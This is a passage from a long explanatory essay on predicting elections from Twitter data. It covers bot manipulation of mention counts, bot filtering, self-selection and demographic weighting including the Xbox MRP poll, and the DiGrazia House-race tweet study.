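In the Delaware race, one of the six in the 2011 paper, it found about ten automated accounts that had posted thousands of tweets linking to articles attacking Chris Coons, the Democrat. The accounts added different hashtags and meaningless characters to the links so that the tweets wouldn't look identical. Most of the accounts led back to the person who ran the website carrying the articles.

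Tweets that attacked Coons by name can't explain why the tweet count predicted that he would lose, because they would have raised his total. They might have contributed to the sentiment method's error, since that method gave him only 38.8%. Metaxas and colleagues didn't report how many of these tweets were in their sample.

Experts disagreed about whether such campaigns mattered. In *Bogus Grass-Roots Politics on Twitter* (Kleiner, 2010), Bernardo Huberman, who had helped forecast film revenues from tweets, doubted that they achieved much, because influencing opinion means reaching millions of people. Filippo Menczer of the Truthy team replied that they cost almost nothing and might encourage supporters to vote or discourage opponents. Both were discussing the effect on voters. Fake tweets can distort a forecast more easily, because they only have to be counted, even if nobody believes them.

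### How much manipulation moves a forecast

Suppose that two candidates have 10,000 genuine mentions each, and automated accounts add to the totals.

| Fake mentions added | A's mentions | B's mentions | A's predicted share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50.0 |
| 10% for A | 11,000 | 10,000 | 52.4 |
| 10% for A and 6% for B | 11,000 | 10,600 | 50.9 |
| 50% for A | 15,000 | 10,000 | 60.0 |

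In general, if A's genuine share is p and fake accounts increase A's mentions by a proportion x, then

predicted share = (1 + x) × p / (1 + x × p)

If fake mentions add 10% to one candidate's genuine total, that candidate appears to be ahead with just over 47.6% of the genuine mentions. In a tied race, the candidate's share would rise to 52.4%, and that 2.4-point error is about as large as the whole error of a typical professional poll. The effect is smaller in a lopsided race, where a candidate with 10% of the genuine mentions would rise to only 10.9%.

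Manipulation on this scale could therefore change which candidate a forecast puts ahead in a close race, but it can't explain the worst errors in the Senate test, which are much more likely to have come from unequal attention to the candidates. In Colorado, Ken Buck had 49.1% of the two-candidate vote and 73.7% of the mentions. If genuine mentions had matched the vote, fake accounts would have had to post nearly two tweets about him for every real one. For Rand Paul in Kentucky, the figure would have been about 15.

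Fake accounts on opposite sides partly cancel out. In *Brexit and bots*, Bruno (2021) studied more than 10 million tweets from around the 2019 British general election and found automated accounts across the whole political spectrum, though in different proportions. Their share of the discussion rose steeply in the days before the vote and fell afterwards. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) similarly reports that, among accounts that retweeted or liked informal Twitter polls during the 2020 US election, the proportion of likely bots was higher in the two weeks before election day than in the two weeks after. Most forecasters use tweets from these final weeks, so a correction for bots based on a quieter month could be too small.

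### Removing the bots

In his 2012 meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello found that no published study had removed spam, propaganda or fake accounts from its data. This included his own study of the 2008 election and the paper on the Senate races, although the Senate paper had warned about the problem. He concluded that accurate forecasts require such filtering, and in his survey he advised researchers to at least apply existing methods.

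*Tweet-Based Election Prediction*, a thesis on Indonesia's 2014 presidential election, compared forecasts made with many different settings. It lists spam removal among the steps that mattered, along with how tweets were collected, sentiment detection and demographic adjustment. This supports Gayo-Avello's advice only weakly, because the thesis tried many settings on a single election. A filter can also make a forecast more accurate by removing real supporters of the candidate whose support the tweets overstated.

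Bot filters are unreliable. *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023), a study of Mexico's 2021 legislative election, notes that Twitter put bots at about 5% of accounts, while academic estimates went as high as 15%. This difference greatly affects the mix of bots and real people that a filter removes. If 50 of every 1,000 accounts were bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots but also flags 10% of real people would flag 45 bots and 95 people. If 150 were bots, it would flag 135 bots and 85 people.

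Mistakenly removing real people doesn't bias the forecast if the detector removes the same share of each side's supporters. But if it removes 10% of A's supporters and only 5% of B's, A's forecast share in a tied race falls from 50% to 48.6%. That error is over half as large as the one from a 10% increase in fake mentions.

There is good reason to expect bot detectors to make uneven mistakes. In *#DebateNight*, Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues (2018) analysed tweets about the first US presidential debate of 2016 and found that automated accounts were 2.5 times as influential as humans, and that pro-Republican bots were more influential than pro-Democratic ones. They cautioned against concluding that software dominated political discussion, because detectors often mistake accounts run by teams of people, such as an organisation's staff, for bots. Removing an organisation's account does not harm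 a forecast, since an organisation has no vote, but removing an enthusiastic volunteer mistaken for a bot does.

A detector can also identify automation correctly and still miss deception, because one person can distort tweet counts by using several accounts, whether or not they are bots. Truthy found one person who had posted the same messages from two accounts, more than 41,000 tweets in all, apparently to make a hashtag look more popular.

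Researchers could instead rely on the platform's suspensions. In Bruno's data, however, the presence of accounts that Twitter removed stayed constant until election day and rose afterwards, while the presence of likely bots did the opposite. The two filters would therefore remove different tweets and could produce different forecasts.

### Accounts run by language models

The nine Massachusetts accounts were caught because they repeated the same text, and the person behind the Delaware accounts had to disguise duplicate messages by hand or with simple tricks. A language model can write a different message for every reply at almost no cost, so repeated text is no longer a reliable sign of a fake account.

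Some of the old methods are still in use. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes at least twelve accounts that promoted a website ranking American universities by safety. Two of them posted replies with the link within minutes of each other, much as the Massachusetts accounts had done. Meta and OpenAI had linked the website to an operation by Stoic, an Israeli marketing firm.

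In *PromptPasta*, Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, describes a network of X accounts that used generative AI. During the 2024 US election, the accounts encouraged distrust of Kamala Harris and support for Donald Trump. They later praised members of his administration, and some then criticised its handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files. X suspended at least 70 accounts during Alethea's investigation. Alethea didn't connect the network to any particular person, group or government.

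Investigators can still find some of these networks despite their varied wording, because the accounts may share links, promote one another or change subject at the same time. But a network that avoids these habits may never appear in a report. As with Truthy, the campaigns that researchers can study are therefore disproportionately clumsy, and researchers can't tell from them what proportion of networks escapes detection.

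### Counting accounts and choosing voters

The simplest defence is to count accounts instead of tweets. The nine Massachusetts accounts would then have added nine to the total rather than 925. In an alternative version of its model, the Mexican study counted each user once and disregarded users with extremely positive or negative scores. This was meant to reduce the influence of bots, which the study didn't try to detect. But ignoring extreme scores may also exclude a party's most loyal voters.

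Counting accounts makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. If the 56,165 accounts in the Massachusetts data had been split evenly between the candidates, adding 10% to one side would have taken about 2,800 fake accounts. Running that many convincing accounts would have been a large job in 2010. Language models make it much easier to write their posts, but someone still has to register the accounts and keep them from being suspended.

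A stronger defence is to decide whom to follow before the campaign starts. Researchers can match Twitter accounts to people on the electoral register and ignore everyone else, so creating new accounts has no effect on the sample. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) compared accounts matched to voters with accounts found through their political tweets. The matched accounts had the lowest bot scores of the groups in the study. Those found through their tweets looked more automated, as did the accounts they retweeted.

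Following a fixed panel restores some of the pollster's control over who enters the sample, but it doesn't keep propaganda out of the data, because real voters pass it on. Each of the 143 people who retweeted the attack on Coakley would have added a mention of her, whether they believed it or, like Carney, were simply astonished by it.

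## Who tweets about politics, and whether weighting can correct for it

Even if researchers removed every fake account and read the remaining tweets correctly, they would know only the views of people who had chosen to tweet. Metaxas and colleagues thought this self-selection largely explained the poor forecasts in the Senate races. They compared collecting social media data to polling the crowd at a political rally and expecting it to represent likely voters. They added that going to every rally wouldn't help much, because the many voters who attend none would still be missing.

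### Sampling the people who will vote

A sample of voters can have a different winner from a sample of all adults. Suppose that three age groups are equally large and vote at the rates of the 2000 US presidential election: 36% of those aged 18 to 24, 50% of those aged 25 to 34 and 68% of those over 35. If 60% of the youngest group, 50% of the middle group and 42% of the oldest support a candidate, that candidate leads with 50.7% among all adults but gets only 48.8% of the votes, because the oldest group casts 68 votes for every 36 from the youngest.

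To make the same correction with tweets, a researcher would need to know each person's age, whether they can vote and whether they have voted before. Metaxas and colleagues saw no reliable way to learn this without invading people's privacy. Even with that information, the researcher could sample only people with an account who had chosen to tweet about the election. Tumasjan and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, agreed that representative results "can only come from a survey of a representative sample", and relied instead on their theory that Twitter pools information as a market does.

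Polls also suffer from self-selection. Pollsters choose whom to call, but most of those people don't answer. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues report in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015) that, by one measure, the response rate of American telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same study, and his colleagues found that many swings in the polls happen because people are keener to respond when their candidate is doing well. Modern polls therefore depend on weighting as well as random selection, and weighting might correct for self-selection on Twitter too.

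Weighting would have to account for the many voters who aren't on Twitter, the many users who never post about politics, and the small number of people who write most of the political tweets.

### Voters who aren't on the platform

In December 2008, only 11% of online American adults used Twitter or a similar service. Germany had 1.8 million Twitter users in June 2009, three months before the election Tumasjan's group studied, and 71% of them had visited the site only once.

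By 2019, 22% of American adults used Twitter. Pew Research Center (2019) found that they were younger, better educated and better paid than adults in general, and more likely to identify as Democrats. They were also somewhat more likely to say that immigrants strengthen the country, although their views on some other subjects hardly differed from everyone else's. Mislove and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users*, had found that American accounts came disproportionately from populous counties and mostly belonged to men.

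In *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research*, Blank (2016) reported that British Twitter users were younger, wealthier and better educated than other internet users, who in turn were younger, wealthier and better educated than people who were offline. Blank found that American users were also younger and wealthier than the rest of the population, but not better educated. A later Pew survey found that they were better educated. Either the users or the survey methods may have changed, so researchers can't assume that a correction from one year will suit another.

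In British voting figures, the difference between Twitter users and everyone else can grow quickly. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* compares the two groups using the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey.

| Vote | Twitter users (%) | Everyone else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 election, Labour to Conservative | 37 to 31 | 31 to 38 |
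| 2016 referendum, Remain to Leave | 68 to 32 | 46 to 54 |
| 2017 election, Labour to Conservative | 54 to 27 | 39 to 45 |

In 2015, Labour led by 6 points among Twitter users and trailed by 7 among everyone else, a difference of 13 points. A forecaster who subtracted those 13 points from Labour's Twitter lead in 2017 would have put the party 14 points ahead among people who weren't on Twitter, when it was actually 6 points behind. Facebook users were closer to the rest of the country, favouring Labour by 46% to 36% in 2017.

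### Users who say nothing about politics

Blank told the blog of the journal *Policy & Internet* that tweets are "even less representative" than Twitter users. He also expected that products used mostly by poorer or older people would be hard to predict from tweets. This may partly explain why film forecasts did so well, since a film can succeed without older viewers, while older people cast a large share of the votes in an election.

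Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023) describes research that measured participation bias, which arises when some users speak up about a topic and others don't. This bias varies by topic and would remain even if everyone joined Twitter. The think tank AEI cites a Pew survey from just before the 2020 US election, in which about 70% of social media users said they rarely or never posted about political and social issues. Only 9% said they posted about them often, and they tended to be strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

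Gayo-Avello wrote in 2011 that social media users couldn't be a representative sample until the vast majority of people used social media regularly. Britain had come close by 2024, when 82% of adults reported using at least one platform, according to NatCen's *Politics and social media* (2025). But 47% of people who mainly used social media had little or no interest in politics, compared with 30% of those who mainly used other media. They were also less likely to hold extreme left-wing or right-wing views (26% against 32%). If political posts seem more extreme than the public, that is probably because of who posts them, since the wider audience is not especially extreme.

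The people who post may lean the opposite way from users as a whole. Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, *People who use social media for politics skew Labour and Remain* reported that the Leave side was nevertheless winning on Twitter. Boulianne and colleagues (2024) surveyed 12,302 people in four countries for *Social media platforms for politics* and found that right-wing users were more likely to post on every platform. A forecaster who adjusted the tweets to the right because Twitter's users leaned left could therefore make the forecast worse.

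### The few who post the most

Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, reported that 6% of US adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of all adults' tweets about politics. Because only 22% of adults used Twitter, these people made up at most 1.3% of the adult population. In Tumasjan and colleagues' German data from 2009, the busiest 4% or so of users wrote 44.3% of the messages. More recently, Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, notes that studies frequently find that a tiny minority produces most of the political content.

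*Vocal Minority versus Silent Majority* (Mustafaraj, Finn and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed figures for one of the six Senate races, the one in Massachusetts. It divides the 56,165 accounts in its data by how often each had tweeted about the race.

| Tweets per account | Accounts | Share of accounts (%) | Share of tweets (%) | Tweets with a hashtag (%) | Retweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
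| 1 | 32,817 | 58.4 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 29.6 |
| 2–4 | 15,165 | 27.0 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 31.7 |
| 5–9 | 4,259 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| 10–49 | 3,350 | 6.0 | 28.2 | 38.9 | 44.3 |
| 50 or more | 574 | 1.0 | 29.5 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

The 574 busiest users together wrote twice as many tweets as the 32,817 people who tweeted once. Only 8% of the busiest users' tweets were plain text, without a link, hashtag or another user's name, compared with 42% of tweets from those who tweeted once. Mustafaraj and colleagues concluded that the busiest users were trying to reach the largest possible audience. One person sent 115 tweets urging others to join Scott Brown's Facebook page.

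Some of the activity was organised. A conservative website, Patriot Action Network, offered its members 30 lists containing 2,758 tweets to copy and paste. Each list had about 60 tweets because that was roughly Twitter's hourly limit. Real people, possibly even voters, post such tweets, but a tweet count includes the most dedicated of them dozens of times each.

Counting each account once would correct for heavy posting. The 574 busiest accounts would fall from 29.5% of the total to 1%, and the people who tweeted once would rise from 14% to 58.4%. But people who tweeted nothing would still be missing, and the hand-labelled tweets from Massachusetts suggest that their absence matters. Those tweets all came from people in the state who had tweeted once, and labelling them by hand avoided the word list's mistakes, but they still overstated Martha Coakley's support by 6 points. The comparison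 isn't perfect, because some of these people may have tweeted only after the result.

### The 2008 election and the *Literary Digest*

Gayo-Avello warned that research on social media was at risk of becoming the next *Literary Digest* poll. In 1936 the American magazine polled its readers, people in telephone directories, and registered car owners about the presidential election. More than two million people replied. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been less than a tenth of a point. The magazine predicted a landslide for the Republican, Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 61% of the vote and every state except Maine and Vermont. George Gallup and other early pollsters predicted the outcome reasonably well from much smaller samples that better represented voters.

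Gayo-Avello's own failed attempt used tweets about the 2008 presidential election. He searched for the names of Barack Obama, John McCain and their running mates, collecting up to 100 tweets per candidate, per county, per day. He concentrated on California, Texas and six swing states, but later dropped Montana, one of the swing states, because he had only 105 users there. The full collection had about 250,000 tweets by 20,000 people.

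The data looked promising because the number of users in each state correlated at 0.99 with the state's population, and the number of tweets jumped during the party conventions and debates. He assigned each user to a candidate with the word-list sentiment method, the most accurate of the four he had tested on declared voters. The table also includes his age-weighted forecast.

| State | Obama's actual share (%) | Forecast (%) | Gap | Age-weighted forecast (%) | Gap |
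|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62.3 | 62.7 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 0.2 |
| Florida | 51.4 | 66.2 | 14.8 | 63.6 | 12.2 |
| Indiana | 50.5 | 64.7 | 14.2 | 59.1 | 8.6 |
| Missouri | 50.1 | 68.1 | 18.0 | 66.9 | 16.8 |
| North Carolina | 50.2 | 66.6 | 16.4 | 68.2 | 18.0 |
| Ohio | 52.3 | 59.8 | 7.5 | 58.4 | 6.1 |
| Texas | 44.1 | 64.4 | 20.3 | 63.4 | 19.3 |

The unweighted forecast had an MAE of 13.10 points and predicted that Obama would comfortably win Texas, which he lost by a wide margin. A random sample of 4,358 people, the number in Gayo-Avello's Texas data, would have had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. He later calculated in a meta-analysis that the past-vote baseline would have had an MAE of only 5.86 points in these states. Counting tweets would have produced an MAE of 15.87 points.

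He considered two explanations. City dwellers and young adults might be more likely to use Twitter and to hold liberal views, or Republicans might use Twitter less or say less about politics there. In all seven states, the more densely populated counties voted more Democratic, and in five they also had more Twitter users for their size. The two exceptions, Texas and Missouri, had the largest forecast errors, while California, where Twitter use was by far the most concentrated in dense counties, had the smallest. An excess of city dwellers among Twitter users therefore can't explain the worst forecasts.

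### Weighting by age

Twitter didn't record users' ages, so Gayo-Avello found them for about 2,500 users by looking up their names and locations in public records. People aged 18 to 29 made up 23.7% of this group, compared with 18% of voters, and those aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5%, compared with 29%. Only about 22% were 45 or over, compared with 53% of voters. Weighting the sample to match the electorate would mean counting each person aged 30 to 44 as about half a person and each person aged 45 or over as about two and a half.

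Age weighting based on each age group's turnout in 2004 reduced the mean absolute error from 13.10 to 11.61 points. Using 2008 turnout, which nobody could have known beforehand, gave 11.63. Gayo-Avello later called the reduction "a significant boost in performance", but the error was still about twice that of the past-vote baseline.

This modest gain may not have come from weighting. The weighted forecast used only the people whose ages he knew, so the sample changed along with the weights. More than half of the improvement came from Indiana, where he had 1,083 users. If he found ages for the same proportion of them as elsewhere, only about 130 remained, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of almost 9 points. In North Carolina, the weighted forecast was less accurate than the unweighted one.

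The test is equally weak as evidence that age didn't matter, because the word list's estimates depended so little on how people voted. At its error rates for declared voters, reducing the true share of Obama supporters in the sample by 10 points would lower the forecast by only about 1.4 points. A large correction for age could therefore have made little difference to the forecast.

Gayo-Avello found only one other early attempt at weighting, for the 2011 Dutch senate election. It combined sentiment analysis with a correction for users' political leanings based on opinion polls. Its mean absolute error was 2 points, compared with 1.33 for a simpler tweet count. Because the method needs polls for its weights, it also couldn't replace them.

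### Why a large sample can be so wrong

A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how a huge collection of data can give a bad estimate:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that appears in the data, ρ (rho) is the correlation between appearing in the data and holding the opinion, and σ (sigma) is the opinion's standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ in that opinion. For a yes-or-no opinion that divides the population evenly, σ is 0.5.

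Meng's formula follows from assigning each person two numbers. The first is 1 if they appear in the data and 0 if they don't, and the second is 1 if they support candidate A and 0 if they don't. The gap between A's share in the data and A's true share equals the covariance of these two numbers divided by f. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by both standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for appearing in the data and σ for supporting A. Dividing this product by f gives the formula.

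Suppose the data include 2% of the population, so √(0.98 / 0.02) is 7. With ρ = 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 7 × 0.5, or 17.5 points. With ρ = 0.005, it is 1.75 points. In a tied race, the larger correlation means that 2.7% of A's supporters appear in the data but only 1.3% of B's, even though both correlations look negligible. With the smaller one, the figures are 2.07% and 1.93%.

In a country of 200 million adults, 2% is four million people. If ρ is 0.05, a sample of those four million has an error as large as the typical error of a random sample of eight people. If ρ is 0.005, the error is typical of a random sample of about 800. Random selection works because it does not depend on people's opinions, which keeps ρ extremely close to zero.

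Collecting more tweets from the same people doesn't change f. Doubling the number of people to 4% of the population, with ρ still at 0.05, would reduce the error only from 17.5 to 12.2 points. A forecaster gains far more by lowering ρ, which weighting tries to do. Weighting by age, sex and education removes the error if tweeters vote like non-tweeters who share those characteristics. Otherwise, some of the error remains.

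### Whether demographics explain the political difference

According to Number Cruncher, the political scientists Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser attributed the original left-wing lean of British Twitter users to their demographic profile. If they were right, a forecaster who knew the users' demographics could have removed most of the lean by weighting. This doesn't show whether the same correction would have worked in 2017, when the lean was much larger.

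Mellon and Prosser's finding also concerns Twitter users in general, including those who never post. Surveys can reach silent users, but a collection of political tweets contains only people who posted about politics. These people can differ politically from silent users of the same age and education.

Other evidence suggests that weighting by demographics isn't enough. Cerina and Duch, in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, write that people's choice of platform often depends directly on their political preferences, and that simple totals from social media samples are usually severely biased. A Gallup survey found that 78% of Americans who don't use social media agree that every citizen should have the right to vote, compared with 69% of those who spend five or more hours a day on it. The link between social media use and attitudes to democracy held across age, gender, income and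 racial groups, so weighting by those characteristics probably wouldn't remove it. However, the survey measured attitudes rather than votes, and people can spend hours on social media without posting.

### The Xbox poll

The best evidence that weighting can correct an unrepresentative sample comes from a daily poll that Wang and colleagues ran on Microsoft's Xbox during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Anyone using the console could answer once a day, and the questions included whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The poll collected 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people.

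Men made up 93% of the respondents but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the respondents but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney, but Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

The researchers corrected the answers with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). They first divided voters into cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. One cell might contain white women over 65 in Ohio who went to college, call themselves moderate Democrats and voted for Obama in 2008. There were 176,256 cells, about one for every two respondents, so averaging the answers within each cell wouldn't have worked.

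They therefore estimated each cell's support with a regression. One model estimated the chance that someone supported either main candidate, and another estimated the chance that such a person supported Obama. In simplified form, the second was

log-odds of supporting Obama = constant + slope × state's last result + adjustments for sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where adjustments can be added together. On this scale, 0 means 50% and 1 means about 73%. Even if no Xbox user belonged to the Ohio cell, the model could estimate the cell's support from other women, other Ohioans, other people over 65 and so on. When a category had little data, the model also pulled its adjustment towards zero so that a few unusual respondents couldn't distort the estimate.

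The next step, poststratification, was to weight the cells by their size in the electorate:

overall support = Σ(N × p) / ΣN

Here N is the number of voters in a cell, p is the cell's estimated support for Obama, and Σ is the sum over all cells. If there were only two cells, men with 45% support for Obama and women with 55%, his overall support would be 45.7% in a sample that was 93% male but 50.3% in an electorate that was 47% male. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls, which were based on interviews with 101,638 people leaving polling stations.

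These steps estimated how people would have voted on the day they answered. To turn these estimates into a forecast, the researchers compared polls from the 2000, 2004 and 2008 campaigns with the results, and adjusted for patterns they found, such as that large early leads tend to shrink.

On the day before the election, the weighted estimate of Obama's national support was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. Even for women over 65, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The final forecast gave Obama an 88% chance of winning, close to the 91% another forecaster calculated from traditional polls.

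This result shows that a forecast does not need a representative sample. It is weaker evidence of how well the method would predict future elections, because the analysis was retrospective. Wang and colleagues used 2008 exit polls so that the method could in principle have run during the campaign, but they published after the vote and could have chosen other cells or models. They compared their estimates with polls and betting markets but not with the past-vote baseline, which would have been a demanding test because Obama was running again and the model already used each state's last result.

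Such a forecast also has less theory behind it than one based on a random sample. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), co-written by a member of the Xbox team, says that opt-in sampling of this kind "lacks a theoretical foundation" and that its margins of error have no clear statistical meaning. Researchers have to judge which characteristics matter and hope they haven't left out anything important.

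### What the Xbox researchers knew

The Xbox users told the researchers whom they would vote for, so the researchers didn't have to guess from a joke about a debate or decide whether a mention was praise. All respondents answered the same question, and each could answer only once a day, so a few enthusiasts couldn't supply a third of the data, as they did in the Massachusetts Twitter data.

The researchers also knew each respondent's party and previous vote, which can matter more than age or sex. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) stresses that MRP needs characteristics strongly related to the outcome. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) reports that the Xbox results, after a correction for demographics, closely followed telephone polls, including a steep fall in Obama's support after his first debate with Romney. If much of that fall came from disheartened Democrats not answering,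 as Gelman argues about such swings in general, then correcting for demographics hadn't removed that effect from either source. A pollster who knows how respondents voted last time can see that fewer of Obama's past supporters are answering and give more weight to those who do.

People who study tweets know far less about the users in their samples. Twitter profiles had no fields for age or sex, and only about half of those in Gayo-Avello's data gave a usable location. He found the ages of roughly one user in eight. Software, including language models, can guess some of the missing details, but a guess at someone's party based on their political tweets can't independently check what those tweets imply about their vote. If Republicans stop tweeting after a bad debate, a researcher without a separate record of their politics can't tell whether they have changed their minds or just stopped posting.

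## Studies that compare many elections

Self-selection would matter less in practice if the candidate mentioned in more tweets still tended to get more votes. Testing this requires many races, and the US House of Representatives has 435 every two years. *More Tweets, More Votes* (DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues, 2013) compared mentions with votes in 795 House races and became the most prominent positive answer to the sceptics. In *Trouble convincing reviewers social media is legitimate?*, a message to other internet researchers, McKelvey hoped the study would show journal reviewers that social media "aren't just spam-infested pools of emoticons".

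### Mentions and votes in 795 House races

The Indiana University group started with a random sample of nearly 3.6 billion tweets, about a tenth of all those posted in the three months before the 2010 and 2012 elections. They kept the 542,969 that named a Democratic or Republican House candidate, 113,985 from 2010 and 428,984 from 2012. They excluded districts where one of the two parties had no candidate, which left 406 races in 2010 and 389 in 2012.

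McKelvey and his colleagues included every contested district, so they couldn't pick the races that suited them. Each race had two main candidates, so they also couldn't choose which parties to include. They could still choose what to count. McKelvey mentioned that full names worked better than usernames or hashtags, which the group could only have learned by comparing each with the election results.

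For each race, they calculated the Republican's share of the two candidates' mentions and of their votes. They then used linear regression, which finds the straight line that comes closest to all the points. For 2010 the line was

Republican vote share = 37.0 + 0.268 × Republican tweet share

On this line, a Republican with 40% of the mentions would get 47.8% of the vote, and one with 60% would get 53.1%. The slope for 2012 was almost the same, at 0.288, even though that sample contained nearly four times as many mentions. The similarity between the two elections is the study's best evidence of a real relationship.

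This result isn't evidence for the tweet-count method, however, which predicts 80% of the vote from 80% of the mentions. On the regression line, 80% of the mentions corresponds to 58.5% of the vote, and the researchers needed the election results to fit that line.

Individual races also lay far from the line. Tweet share accounted for 26% of the variation in vote share (R² = 0.26), and the paper's other figures imply that the actual vote typically differed from the line's prediction by about 14.5 points.

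### Incumbents and party loyalty

People on Twitter may talk more about incumbents, who usually win. If so, mentions and votes would be correlated even if the tweets contained no further information about support. DiGrazia and colleagues therefore fitted a second equation for 2010 that included several other facts about each race.

| Variable in the full equation | Difference between two districts | Difference in Republican vote share (points) |
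|---|---|---|
| Republican tweet share | 1 point | 0.022 |
| Republican incumbent | Yes rather than no | 11.06 |
| John McCain's share in 2008 | 1 point | 0.776 |
| White share of the population | 1 point | 0.129 |
| Republican share of mentions on CNN | 1 point | 0.002 |

The equation also included the district's median age, income, education and proportion of women, none of which had a clear effect. Its R² was 0.92.

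With these controls, the tweet coefficient fell from 0.268 to 0.022. A Republican who went from none of the mentions to all of them would gain 2.2 percentage points of the vote, compared with 27 points without the controls. The smaller gain is a fifth of the advantage of being the incumbent. The researchers calculated that a one-standard-deviation increase in tweet share, about 32 points, was associated with a 0.7-point increase in vote share. They called such effects "substantively meaningful", but 0.7 points would decide only the closest races.

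Counting people instead of tweets gave a slightly larger coefficient, 0.027, so a few very active accounts don't explain the result. DiGrazia and colleagues also concluded that tweets were a better indicator than television coverage. CNN was a weak benchmark, because a national news channel has little reason to mention most House candidates.

The controls cover only 2010, because states had redrawn their districts by 2012 and the matching population data weren't available yet. The finding that tweets still matter after allowing for incumbency and party therefore rests on 406 races in one election, although in the abstract it comes right after a mention of all 795 races.

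The incumbency variable also treats a race against a sitting Democrat the same as a race for an open seat, because it is 1 if the Republican holds the seat and 0 otherwise. If sitting Democrats attract both tweets and votes, the tweet coefficient will include some of their advantage. Oklahoma's 2nd, one of the districts that the model predicted badly, had elected a Democratic congressman while voting heavily for McCain. A separate variable for Democratic incumbents would probably have improved that prediction, and might have reduced the tweet coefficient further.

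The coefficient may also be too small. The 2010 sample averaged 281 mentions per race, and many races must have had far fewer, because one candidate often had 100% of them. Small counts add random noise to a candidate's share of mentions, and this noise pulls the coefficient towards zero, so a complete collection of tweets might have shown a stronger relationship.

### Why any mention might help

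The study ignored what the tweets said about a candidate. "I love Nancy Pelosi" and "Nancy Pelosi should be impeached" each counted as one mention of Pelosi. DiGrazia and colleagues offered two explanations of why this worked. People may say a name more often when they have positive feelings about it, as psychologists have found for words in general. Or strong candidates may attract more comment from supporters and opponents alike.

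Fabio Rojas, one of the four researchers, preferred the second explanation. "Think of this as a measurement of buzz", he said in the university's announcement, *Study finds more tweets means more votes for political candidates* (2013). He argued that people talk about someone they dislike only if that person is important. He also said on television that "People don't like to talk about losers", according to Inside Elections' *A Final Comment on Twitter and Election Forecasting*.

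People do like to talk about some losing candidates and parties. Christine O'Donnell had twice as many mentions as her opponent in Delaware, and the FDP's mentions rose in 2013 because it was losing. Jason Linkins of HuffPost replied to Rojas by congratulating "the next Mayor of New York City, Anthony Weiner", who was then attracting enormous attention because of a scandal and lost the primary a month later.

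Rojas's argument is more plausible for ordinary House races, where many challengers are unknown and nobody tweets about them. In *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* (Roll Call, 2013), the political analyst Stuart Rothenberg suggested that tweet counts might reflect name recognition. But if people talk about candidates because they already know who is strong, tweet counts mostly duplicate what a forecaster could learn from incumbency and past results. That would explain why adding the controls removed most of the coefficient.

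DiGrazia and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for August, September and October and found similar effects in all three months. They took this as evidence that the result was robust. The similarity also suggests that tweet share mainly reflected lasting features of a race, because a measure of changing opinion should become more informative as voters make up their minds.

### Predicting tweets from votes

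The statistician Andrew Gelman commented on a draft in an April 2013 blog post, *The Tweets-Votes Curve*. He praised the data but doubted that tweets would be much use for forecasting, since most House races are predictable anyway. He thought they might help more in elections with many candidates or little other information. He also rejected the draft's claim that "social media matters", because the data showed only that popular candidates get more mentions.

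Gelman proposed reversing the analysis and using votes to predict tweets. McKelvey replied that it seemed unintuitive to predict tweets from something that happened later. Gelman answered that votes measure support that already existed during the campaign, and that this support might lead people to tweet.

The published figures are enough to try his suggestion. The slope for predicting votes from tweets, multiplied by the slope for predicting tweets from votes, equals R². Dividing the R² of 0.26 by the first slope, 0.268, gives a second slope of 0.97. On average, a candidate whose share of the vote was 10 points higher had a share of mentions almost 10 points higher.

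That is close to the one-to-one match that the tweet-count method assumes, but it holds only on average. At any given level of support, tweet shares had a standard deviation of about 28 points, so a candidate who won 50% of the vote could easily have had 25% or 75% of the mentions.

The result agrees well with the test on six Senate races, where the tweet count was off by 25 to 40 points in three states. Errors of that size look very strange in a single race but are fairly normal across the 406 House races. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because one tested whether tweets and votes are related at all, while the other measured how close a forecast comes to the actual vote.

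### The claim of 404 correct predictions

The dispute reached a wider public on 11 August 2013, when the Washington Post published Rojas (2013), *How Twitter can help predict an election*. Rojas wrote that social media "will undermine the polling industry" and put campaign pollsters out of work. He also claimed that "our Twitter data predicted the winner in 404 out of 406 competitive races" in 2010. He attributed all 542,969 mentions to 2010, although four-fifths came from 2012.

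Critics saw the problem within days. In *No, You Can’t Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, Nagler (2013) pointed to the researchers' own graph, in which many Republicans lost despite getting most of the mentions and many won with few. He guessed that the figure of 404 came from the full equation, which also used incumbency and McCain's vote.

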